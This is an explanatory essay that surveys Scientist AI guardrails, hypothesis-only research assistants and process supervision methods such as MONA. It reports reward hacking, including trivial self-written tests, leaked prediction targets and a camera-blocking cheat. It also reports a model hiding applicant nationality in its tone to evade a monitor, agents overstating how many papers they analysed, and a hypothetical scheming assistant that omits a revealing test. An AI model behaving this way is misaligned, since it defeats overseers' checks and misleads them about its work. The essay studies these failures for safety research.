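Factual syntax and the Explainer's statements are meant to help. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalise reasons that sound good but don't support the conclusion, because such reasons would be inconsistent. For beliefs that no statement captures, they return to the rarity argument, saying that these beliefs would still have to produce a coordinated set of false answers.

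In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing, people could trust a Predictor's confident answers, even though it might still fail to report something it has learned. The guardrail can then refuse when the Predictor is uncertain. A claim that a harm will happen is not yet definitely true or false, so he would ask whether the harm's probability under the posterior lies in a certain range, such as 0.90 to 0.95, because that question has a definite answer, at least in principle.

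However, this trust is justified only in the limit of infinite training, and only for most of the questions people ask. The paper acknowledges that after a finite amount of training, a Predictor may be overconfident on some unusual questions, much as scientists can be confident in a theory until someone tests it under new conditions. Alignment researchers would ask many unusual questions, because they often study systems that do not exist yet.

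When asked after the talk which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio mentioned that the latent statements might drift in meaning, so that "this action is safe", for example, comes to stand for something else inside the network. He had arguments against this but could not rule it out. He suggested testing whether the statements still mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean.

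### Predictions that change what they predict

A Predictor whose answers can change the outcome might seem to choose which future to bring about. Bengio and colleagues respond by training it on questions of the form "What happens if the system releases the answer q?" The Predictor treats q as fixed from outside, so each question has one correct answer under the posterior, and the scaffold chooses q instead of the Predictor.

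Critics of the 2025 proposal argued that a Predictor that ignored its own influence would forecast a slightly different world from the one in which people read its forecasts. The 2026 version addresses much of this objection by making the effect of releasing an answer part of the question.

Sometimes no answer would be right, though. Imagine that drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 20%. Any lower forecast brings them back and raises the real chance to 80%. The scaffold is supposed to pick the forecast with the smallest error, but that forecast, about 50%, would still be off by about 30 percentage points. In this example the forecast is merely inaccurate, but such an error would become a safety problem if the question were about harm and the error took the estimate below the guardrail's threshold.

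### A flawed prior or dataset

The theorem uses the posterior even to define danger, so a Predictor counts as dangerous if the posterior gives a high enough probability that its answers would lead to harm. If the data contains too little about a hazard, the posterior might miss it, and a harmful Predictor could count as safe. Someone might also choose the prior or the data so that honest answers lead people toward harm.

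Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad prior does not inherently favor harmful outcomes. Most poisoned text would enter the dataset only as a record that somebody wrote it. Thin evidence should lead to uncertainty and make the guardrail stricter. And if the posterior came to favor a hidden malicious agent as the explanation for the data, the estimated probability of harm would rise, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

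These replies make accidental bias less worrying, but the safety argument still depends on good data. The paper leaves open whether a dataset is informative enough to recognise the relevant hazards, and it does not analyse deliberate tampering with the data. Even with a perfect Predictor, the argument also assumes that a guardrail which checks answers one at a time would keep the total risk within the limit.

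### Doubts from outside

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, wrote in his introduction that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. He did not name them, but he raised several doubts of his own during the interview.

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Bengio, Wiblin questioned whether factual syntax would generalise beyond the sciences. He could imagine it carrying over well to a field like psychology, or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. The posterior should behave that way when evidence is thin, but a network that had misunderstood the syntax could be confidently wrong.

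Wiblin also raised an older criticism, that the system would be too easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Bengio agreed and said he plans to build an agent in roughly this way. The same network would propose actions and estimate their harm, and he would train both abilities together so that the agent would not learn to exploit mistakes in the guardrail. An agent trained separately might find such mistakes, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. The published theorem does not cover the planned agent.

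Bengio's claims in that 80,000 Hours interview were stronger than the paper's. He said the protection extends to anything a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck, and put the level of safety at around 99.999%. He also said that adding noise during training helps secure the guarantee. The paper, published three months later, gives no such percentage and lists the effect of noise on C_bad as a matter for further study.

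Other critics doubt that a system can learn what causes what without acting on the world. Two things may occur together because one causes the other, or because something else causes both, and more records of the same kind may not show which. This affects safety as well as accuracy, because the guardrail has to estimate what releasing an answer would cause. Bengio responds that the Predictor can learn from records of other agents' experiments without running any itself, but this works only where someone has already run a relevant experiment.

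### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm from the guarantee:

- misuse by people who deliberately apply an honest Predictor to a harmful purpose;
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing and do not form a coordinated pattern;
- harm from agents that developers build on top of the Predictor;
- attacks through specially written queries or documents;
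- problems that arise when several Predictors interact.

They also leave it to the designers to specify the right harm, which they describe as a very difficult question.

The safety theorem does not cover honest mistakes. This is a serious omission for alignment research, because Bowkis and colleagues feared such mistakes even from assistants with no hidden objective. A well-calibrated Predictor should make fewer of them, but that depends on the Scientist AI paper's separate argument for accuracy.

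The exclusion of agents matters because LawZero's planned guardrail would monitor them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a case with a different guardrail, SafePred. An agent handling an appeal to have a video restored was about to file a dispute. SafePred returned a risk score of zero, and the agent took this to mean that all the procedural conditions had been met and went ahead as planned. This is only one case, and SafePred is not a Scientist AI, but it shows how an agent can read more into a forecast than the forecast supports. That could happen even if the forecaster were perfectly honest.

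### Experiments that could prove it wrong

Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow range of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for the claim. If researchers tested 1,000 randomly chosen Predictors and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the true fraction of dangerous Predictors was below about 0.3%, which is far above 1 in a billion.

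R_shell is also difficult to measure because it concerns randomly initialised networks at every level of loss. Almost all such networks are poor predictors, so random sampling would hardly ever reach the low-loss bands where a useful Predictor would be. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are.

A different experiment would test C_bad by comparing Predictors with about the same loss and checking whether anything that affects training, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, distinguishes the dangerous ones. If something did, training might be able to favour dangerous Predictors by accident. The experiment would need a safe stand-in for danger, such as a harmless pattern of coordinated errors.

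The assumptions about language are probably the easiest to test. Researchers could ask a Predictor whether a claim is true and whether a particular person would say it, and check that it distinguishes the two questions. They could also translate or reword a question, or ask about a statement and its opposite, and check whether the probabilities are consistent. These tests would be most useful in areas such as politics, where there are few verified facts. LawZero could try all of them on the small model it plans to train from scratch.

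## What if the AI only proposes hypotheses and people run the experiments?

A hypothesis-only assistant, which could be a Scientist AI or an ordinary language model, leaves people to choose and run the experiments. Similar systems already work in biology, so there is some evidence about the quality of their suggestions.

In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, the system starts with some data and estimates how probable each of several competing theories is. It then suggests experiments that would help tell the theories apart. People run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. The system updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats.

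### Choosing an informative experiment

An experiment is informative if it is likely to leave researchers less uncertain about which theory is right. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the theories and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely theories give an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy falls to 0 once one of them is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is

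H before the experiment − expected H after it

The second term is an average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is.

Suppose researchers want to know why a model is sycophantic, and two theories seem equally likely. Either the model treats the user's opinion as evidence about the answer, or its training has taught it to please the user. One experiment would attribute the same wrong opinion to somebody other than the user. If the first theory is right the model should still give way, and if the second is right it should not. Say the result favours the true theory 90% of the time. Whichever result comes back, one theory then has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is

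−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the experiment yields about 0.53 bits.

An easier experiment would be to ask the model why it changed its answer. If its explanation favours the true theory only 60% of the time, 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain, so the experiment provides about 0.03 bits of information. Even if the errors were independent, researchers would have to repeat it at least 19 times to learn as much as they would from the first experiment.

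These figures depend on the system's own probabilities, so an overconfident system will undervalue good tests. If it starts out 99% sure of one theory, it will calculate an expected gain of only about 0.02 bits for the better experiment and rank it near the bottom of the list, even if the theory is wrong and the experiment could show that.

There are far too many possible experiments to score them all. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a generator, using GFlowNets, to suggest experiments more often the more informative they are. This training would use simulated results. The system would pick an experiment, sample a theory according to its probability, and simulate a result as if that theory were true. It would then compare the probability of the result under that theory with its probability overall. In the example, a result that favours the true theory scores log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85,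 and a misleading one scores log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32. The average over many simulations is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53

which is the information gain again. A second network would learn to predict this quantity, so that the generator could train on cheap estimates.

Some informative experiments would be dangerous or unethical, and the guardrail would have to screen them out. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a system designing experiments might find ways to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding such plans from the experiments it can consider.

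### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, the best-known working system, searches for hypotheses that a language model rates highly, and the laboratory work happens elsewhere. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that Co-Scientist has no explicit probabilities for competing theories and no step that designs experiments to distinguish between them.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system whose components all run on Google's Gemini model. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. One component searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. Another reviews the drafts for errors and novelty. A third runs a tournament in which the model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner, which gains points under the Elo system used to rate chess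 players. Other components combine or rewrite the leading hypotheses, and the new versions compete too. The system also summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to its instructions for the next round.

Co-Scientist's ratings of its own ideas rose the longer it ran, but because the system judged itself, they are weak evidence that the ideas improved. In a small blind comparison on 11 research goals, experts ranked its ideas against those of three other models. Its average rank was 2.36, the best of the four but only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference.

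The laboratory results are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked existing drugs and chose five, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells. Some of these already had evidence in their favour. Gottweis and colleagues then asked the AI for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, and experts picked three. One of them, KIRA6, inhibited one leukaemia cell line at an eighteenth of the concentration needed for a non-leukaemia control line. But two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control was.

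In a study of liver fibrosis, experts chose three targets from the AI system's list, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who led the study, had picked two drugs himself and neither helped. That is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If exactly two of the five worked, both would be among the AI's three by chance 3 times in 10.

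Co-Scientist also took two days or less to propose an explanation of how certain genes spread between bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out the same explanation and had not yet published it. This shows that the system can reach a difficult hypothesis from limited background. But the team also spent those years running the experiments that made the hypothesis believable, and the system ran none.

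Even this much confirmation is unusual. Most idea-generating systems stop once a judge has called their ideas novel, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science.

People did more than the laboratory work. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent up to an hour defining the goal and about three hours reviewing candidates. Nobody reports testing the drugs that the experts turned down, so we can't tell how much the results depended on the quality of the AI's list and how much on the skill of the people who chose from it.

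Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the experimental data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for drugs against dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed drugs, people tested them on retinal cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more. Its best candidate was ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' ability to clear debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found an improvement, but a difference this large is a good reason for people to analyse the data themselves or at least repeat the analysis.

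### An agent with a limited job

Co-Scientist works internally as an agent, and only its outward role is restricted: it makes proposals and people do the experiments. Google DeepMind calls it an agent and contrasts agents with chatbots that only answer queries. A supervising component decides which part of the system to run next and when to stop. The system keeps a memory of its progress, searches the web and can call other AI models.

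This arrangement would not remove an unintended goal from the AI, but experts would read its written proposal before anything happened outside the system. The web searches are a small exception, since a search is already an outside action.

The AI may not stay limited to proposing hypotheses, either. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. But Gottweis and colleagues suggest connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories to form an autonomous closed loop, and improving it with reinforcement learning from experimental feedback. Such training would break the consequence-invariance rule.

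### How good are the ideas?

The largest study of AI research ideas asked scientists to judge suggestions based on their own work. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the research question and background from recent preprints, without the hypotheses, and had the models propose their own. Each preprint author then rated five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists submitted 25,139 sets of ratings, mostly in biology and medicine.

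The average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. Models that reason before answering produced more varied ideas than those that don't. But every model proposed null hypotheses (claims that something has no effect) less often than the scientists did. This could be a particular weakness in alignment research, where a useful hypothesis might be that a promising fix makes no difference outside the tests.

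Automated judges did poorly. When Bao and colleagues had three models score the same ideas, the correlation with the scientists' ratings did not exceed 0.35 on any measure. Most of the models in the study are now more than a year old, and Co-Scientist's simulated debates are more elaborate than a single request for a score, but its tournament relies on the same kind of judgement. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, and 69% of the time it picked the idea that a biologist considered more novel.

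Scientists gave these ratings before anyone had tried the ideas, and an earlier experiment shows how much that can matter. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), reviewers who didn't know the source of the ideas rated AI ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas, randomly assigning them 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Each researcher spent an average of about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

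| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After the experiments, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see when it barely beat a simple alternative, and they noticed when comparisons were missing or a method needed a lot of computing.

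The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and all concerned ways of prompting language models. Today's models may well have better ideas. Reviewers' scores before the experiments were mostly a poor guide to their scores afterwards, which is probably the more lasting lesson. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

Newer evidence is mixed. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimated the likely impact of AI ideas from citations to similar papers. The AI ideas scored 0.387, against 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same work. However, this estimate correlates only weakly with a paper's actual citations (0.155), so the difference is a poor guide to the impact of any particular idea. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites DeepScientist, a system that generated about 5,000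 ideas, of which 21 (about 1 in 240) led to real innovations. People couldn't spend 100 hours on each of so many ideas, so a hypothesis-only assistant would need to be good at discarding its own weak suggestions.

### What the assistant loses without quick feedback

An agent that runs its own experiments can drop a bad idea within minutes and use the failure to choose the next one. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, measured the benefit of this feedback. They built software that turned written ideas into code, ran the experiments and returned the scores. In one comparison, GPT-5 looked for ways to train a small language model faster. It proposed up to 240 ideas either independently or in three rounds of 80, with earlier results available in the later rounds. The two methods did about equally well at first, but from the second round onwards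 the one with feedback found clearly better ideas.

A second task was to improve a method for training a small model on mathematics. The original method reached 48.0% accuracy. The best of 50 independent ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60.4%, and a search with feedback reached 69.4%. The search tried more ideas, so feedback doesn't account for the whole difference. More than half of the improvement was possible without feedback, though someone had to run all 50 ideas to find the best one.

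Even with feedback, two of the three models stopped improving early. When Si and colleagues used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the average idea improved but the best did not, because the model converged on a few simple ideas. So the benefit came from showing the model earlier results, which can be done without rewarding it for them.

A hypothesis-only assistant could therefore get the same feedback, but later. In biology the delay may hardly matter, because waiting for a person adds little time to an experiment that takes weeks. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, whereas a computer can check a program almost at once. An agent in the sycophancy study could make 48 half-hour attempts in a day on a single chip, and few people would keep starting new runs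 through the night. Co-Scientist's record in biology is therefore weak evidence of how much the same restriction would hinder alignment research.

Chen and colleagues also found that giving their automated researchers human ideas did not improve the results. This suggests that, for problems with a quick and reliable score, being able to test and revise ideas matters more than where the first idea came from. An assistant limited to proposing hypotheses loses that ability and contributes only ideas, which are already easy to produce. Google DeepMind expects validation to become the bottleneck as AI makes ideas abundant. In a 2026 survey by Google and MIT researchers, more scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

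The results of failed experiments are especially easy to lose. Gottweis and colleagues list Co-Scientist's lack of access to negative results as a limitation, since most such results are never published. A laboratory that used a hypothesis-only assistant would have to record its failed experiments and report them to the assistant, which might otherwise keep suggesting things that people had already tried.

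Slow feedback has one safety advantage. While Si and colleagues were developing their training task, models several times changed the code so that the small model had access to the words it was supposed to predict. An assistant that never receives the score has fewer chances to discover such shortcuts, and a person who writes the code might notice one in the proposal.

### Can people catch a bad suggestion?

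People are not a very reliable filter for an assistant's suggestions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, people's scores for ideas mostly failed to predict which ones would work. Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred ideas similar to their own, and that how probable an idea seemed influenced them more than twice as much as its novelty. An assistant that could predict these preferences could make the suggestion it favoured look familiar and safe.

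The experiment is a stronger check, because a useless drug will fail in a trial however persuasive the case for it was. The 43 researchers who carried out ideas also changed about three details per project, such as the data, measures or comparisons, so people who do the work do examine the design. An assistant that writes no code could still recommend training data that would create a backdoor, but only in a proposal that people read.

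Leaving something out would be much harder to detect. Suppose researchers ask a scheming assistant how to find out whether its successor is scheming. It could list ten sensible tests that the successor would pass and omit an eleventh that the successor would fail. The researchers could then run all ten tests correctly and reach the wrong conclusion, even though the assistant told them nothing false. An honest assistant with a gap in its knowledge might give them the same list.

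Researchers could reduce this risk by writing down their own hypotheses before they see the assistant's, or by asking several unrelated models. Co-Scientist lets scientists enter their own hypotheses in its tournament, but the same model judges them. Researchers could also record the assistant's forecast for each experiment before running it. If results it had called 90% likely happened only 60% of the time, people would know not to rely on its probabilities. Recording forecasts would expose overconfidence but wouldn't reveal a missing test.

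All of this assumes that people do the remaining steps themselves. A team that can't keep up with the suggestions might ask a coding agent to write and run the experiments, and that agent could hide a flaw in the code.

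## Can an assistant be trained on its steps instead of its results?

A hypothesis-only assistant leaves most of the research to people. An assistant under process supervision could still write code, run experiments and read the results. Process supervision restricts only its training, in which a checker rewards the assistant's steps instead of its results.

### Ought's case for checking the steps

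In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory, argued for this approach in *Supervise process, not outcomes*. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on the score of its final results. At the other, they divide the task into parts that people understand and check each part separately. People often trust things because they understand how they work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and its plan, although they had never seen a similar telescope do so.

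Ought built a research assistant called Elicit on this principle. Suppose a user wants to know whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The question breaks down like this:

- Were the participants blinded?
  - Was there a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs mention placebos?
    - Does this paragraph say that there was one?
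  - Did the participants know which group they were in?
- Were the researchers blinded?

A small model can answer the question about a single paragraph, give its confidence and point to the words it relied on. A person can check that answer quickly, and developers can collect many similar examples for training. If the final answer is wrong, someone can trace the error to a particular sub-question.

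Stuhlmüller and Byun expected training on steps to suit alignment research because the results of that research are hard to observe. They grouped it with long-range forecasting and AI policy as work where gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". If developers could train AI only on outcomes, it would improve faster at tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos, than at alignment research. They also argued that a system has no reason to game an outcome measure that nobody uses in training, and that small, well-understood parts leave less room for hidden plans.

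Ought's staff thought that for a sufficiently capable system there would be little difference between advising and acting. They therefore did not rely on Elicit being limited to giving advice, and thought its safety had to come from how they built and trained its parts.

### What became of Ought and Elicit

Ought expected strong pressure to train on results instead. A developer can almost always improve a system's score on one measure by training all its parts together on that measure, but the parts then no longer have clear, separate jobs. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system might reject such changes to itself. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Ought's argument asked why anyone maintaining the system would build in a rule to reject them, given the pressure to improve results.

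Elicit's main commercial focus is now drug development, and it never became mainly a tool for alignment research. When a reader asked in 2022 whether Elicit might speed up capabilities research more than safety research, Ought replied that it would focus on supporting safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted "We're not doing this very well today". Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company, which had raised $9 million and employed most of Ought's former staff. Ought itself expected to do very little for the next few years. After the split, Elicit still mentioned technical alignment research as one of its aims, along with AI policy and better decisions in general.

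Elicit used to take every literature review through the same sequence of searching, screening and extracting data. It later introduced agents that can plan more varied research (Elicit, 2025). Stuhlmüller explained the current design in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He had asked several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had really analysed, the replies indicated that they had not covered all 100. He blames training that rewards a convincing final report.

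Elicit's solution is to have the agent write its plan in a small programming language. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, so an instruction to screen every paper does apply to every paper. This is process supervision during use. The models that read the papers have still had outcome-based training, so Elicit's experience is little evidence of whether training a model on its steps would make it safer. Stuhlmüller considers it an open question how much to check the process and how much to check the output.

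### Early tests in mathematics

The first careful comparisons of training on steps and training on results used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on primary-school problems. In the outcome-based version, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

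Uesato and colleagues counted wrong final answers and asked people to look for mistakes in the steps of solutions whose final answer was right. In some versions, a second model, called a reward model, scored many attempts at each problem and helped choose one.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Mistakes in the working, when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
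| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, plus a reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, plus a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on steps barely changed how often the model answered correctly, but it seems to have made the working more reliable. In one example, the outcome-trained model correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for mistakes are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

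A year later, process supervision also produced more correct answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models based on GPT-4 and a harder set of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps as good, bad or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict these labels. The model scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 98% each would give a score of about 82%, but if one of them were at 20%, the score would drop to about 17%.

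This reward model chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

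This conclusion has not held up as a general rule. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them by reinforcement learning. Companies have since trained their reasoning models largely on results. Theory also gives reason to doubt that training on results is inherently worse. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data covers enough of the possible situations, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps as tasks get longer. That can still be a lot more data, but the gap does not grow exponentially, as researchers had feared it would. The theorem covers how much data a model needs to score well, not whether the score measures the right thing.

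### Steps toward a known answer

These experiments rewarded steps, but the right answer still influenced the rewards. The people who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues could see a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer, and mostly showed them solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. Finding those solutions required checking the answers automatically.

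Other methods use the final answer even more directly. A developer can take a half-finished solution, have a model complete it 100 times and score the latest step by how many attempts succeed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows that a score of this general kind can be an ideal step reward. But such a score rewards a step for its results, so a step that quietly rigs the final test would score very well.

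Alignment researchers often have no correct answer to show the labeller. For example, nobody has a list of which future models are scheming. The success of step labels in mathematics therefore doesn't show that people could label steps well in a safety assessment. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, as Uesato and colleagues point out, because bad reasoning there usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users to raise their satisfaction scores.

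### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method that keeps later results out of the rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is short-sighted, but an overseer who looks further ahead supplies the reward. The overseer could be a person, a group of people or another model.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. When the model takes an action at step i, training pushes it to maximise

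r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this sum with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here s is the current situation and a is the action. The first term is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

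In an invented example, an assistant writes a test for sycophancy and then trains a model to pass it. The overseer gives a rigorous test 0.8, but the trained model later scores only 0.5 on it. An easy test gets 0.6, and the trained model scores 1.0. If γ is 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, giving 1.3 for the rigorous test and 1.6 for the easy one, so the assistant learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards the writing of the test with the overseer's score alone, so the assistant learns to write rigorous ones. Even if the overseer noticed no difference and gave both tests 0.7, the assistant would have no incentive under MONA to write the easy one.

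Farquhar and colleagues call the easy test a multi-step reward hack, because writing it increases the reward only in combination with a later step. MONA is meant to prevent such hacks even when the overseer can't recognise them. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks, where one action fools the overseer immediately.

The assistant can still see the results of its experiments and react to them. If a fix for sycophancy fails, the failure becomes part of the situation s, and the overseer can consider it when judging the next proposal. But the failure never lowers the reward for proposing that fix. MONA therefore keeps the quick feedback that a hypothesis-only assistant loses, at least while the assistant is working.

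MONA is less strict than the consequence-invariance rule for Scientist AI. That rule forbids rewarding an answer for what anyone expects it to lead to, and the overseer's approval in MONA is a reward of this kind. A MONA assistant would still be an agent that learns to take actions with promising consequences, but it would learn the overseer's view of which consequences are promising.

### Testing MONA on loan decisions

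In one of their three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, assess invented loan applications in two steps. It first had to rewrite each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, while a monitoring model penalised any mention of it. It then had to accept or reject the application based only on the rewritten version. The researchers deliberately biased the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

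With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it wrote approvingly of a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the rewritten version included a warning that the same figures left very little disposable income. Such changes greatly reduced the model's score, confirming that its decisions depended on nationality.

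The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, except that the rewriting step was no longer rewarded based on the final decision. It scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

Part of the hiding had little to do with the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still hid nationality in the tone, probably because it was already reluctant to mention it before this training.

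Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's judgement with a result. They based approval of the rewriting step on how well a fixed copy of the model then made the loan decision. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its rewrites, and the reward hacking returned. So the overseer has to approve steps by predicting whether they will work. An overseer who runs the experiment first and then approves the steps that worked is using outcome-based training again.

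In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests that its programs passed. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests that the researchers withheld.

### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained on results. That may not matter if the measure is faulty, as it was in these experiments, but MONA can make the model less capable if the measure is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a mistake. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

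The size of this drawback for research is unknown. Two of the experiments had only two steps, and the third used a small grid. Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring for today's systems and see MONA as preparation for systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

Developers could also compromise by giving each step credit for rewards that arrive within the next few steps. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon generally made the program better at its task but also more likely to cheat. Choosing the length of a step involves a similar tradeoff. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately, as long as it is too small to do unacceptable damage. For an alignment assistant, one training run might be a reasonable step, but a month of unsupervised work would be too long.

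Little follow-up work has been done. Heath (2026) returned to the grid experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In this experiment, a program should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original team's published results, a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the program still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

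This is weak evidence about learned overseers in general. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and a program that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat. The learned overseer also relied on a model trained to predict cheating, so someone had to know in advance what cheating looked like. MONA was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Still, the result shows that the method's usefulness depends heavily on the overseer.

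### Can people tell which steps are good?

Under MONA, the obvious remaining way for the assistant to earn an undeserved reward is to persuade the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and their analysis of the model's incentives includes influencing the overseer's current approval. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch also applies here, because an assistant trained on approval of its steps could become very good at writing steps that look careful.

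Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single bad step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps, and that developers can make the steps smaller or give overseers AI tools. This is reasonable for code, where a reviewer can test one function at a time. It is less convincing for a safety assessment in which every test is sound but an important test is missing, because no individual step contains the mistake.

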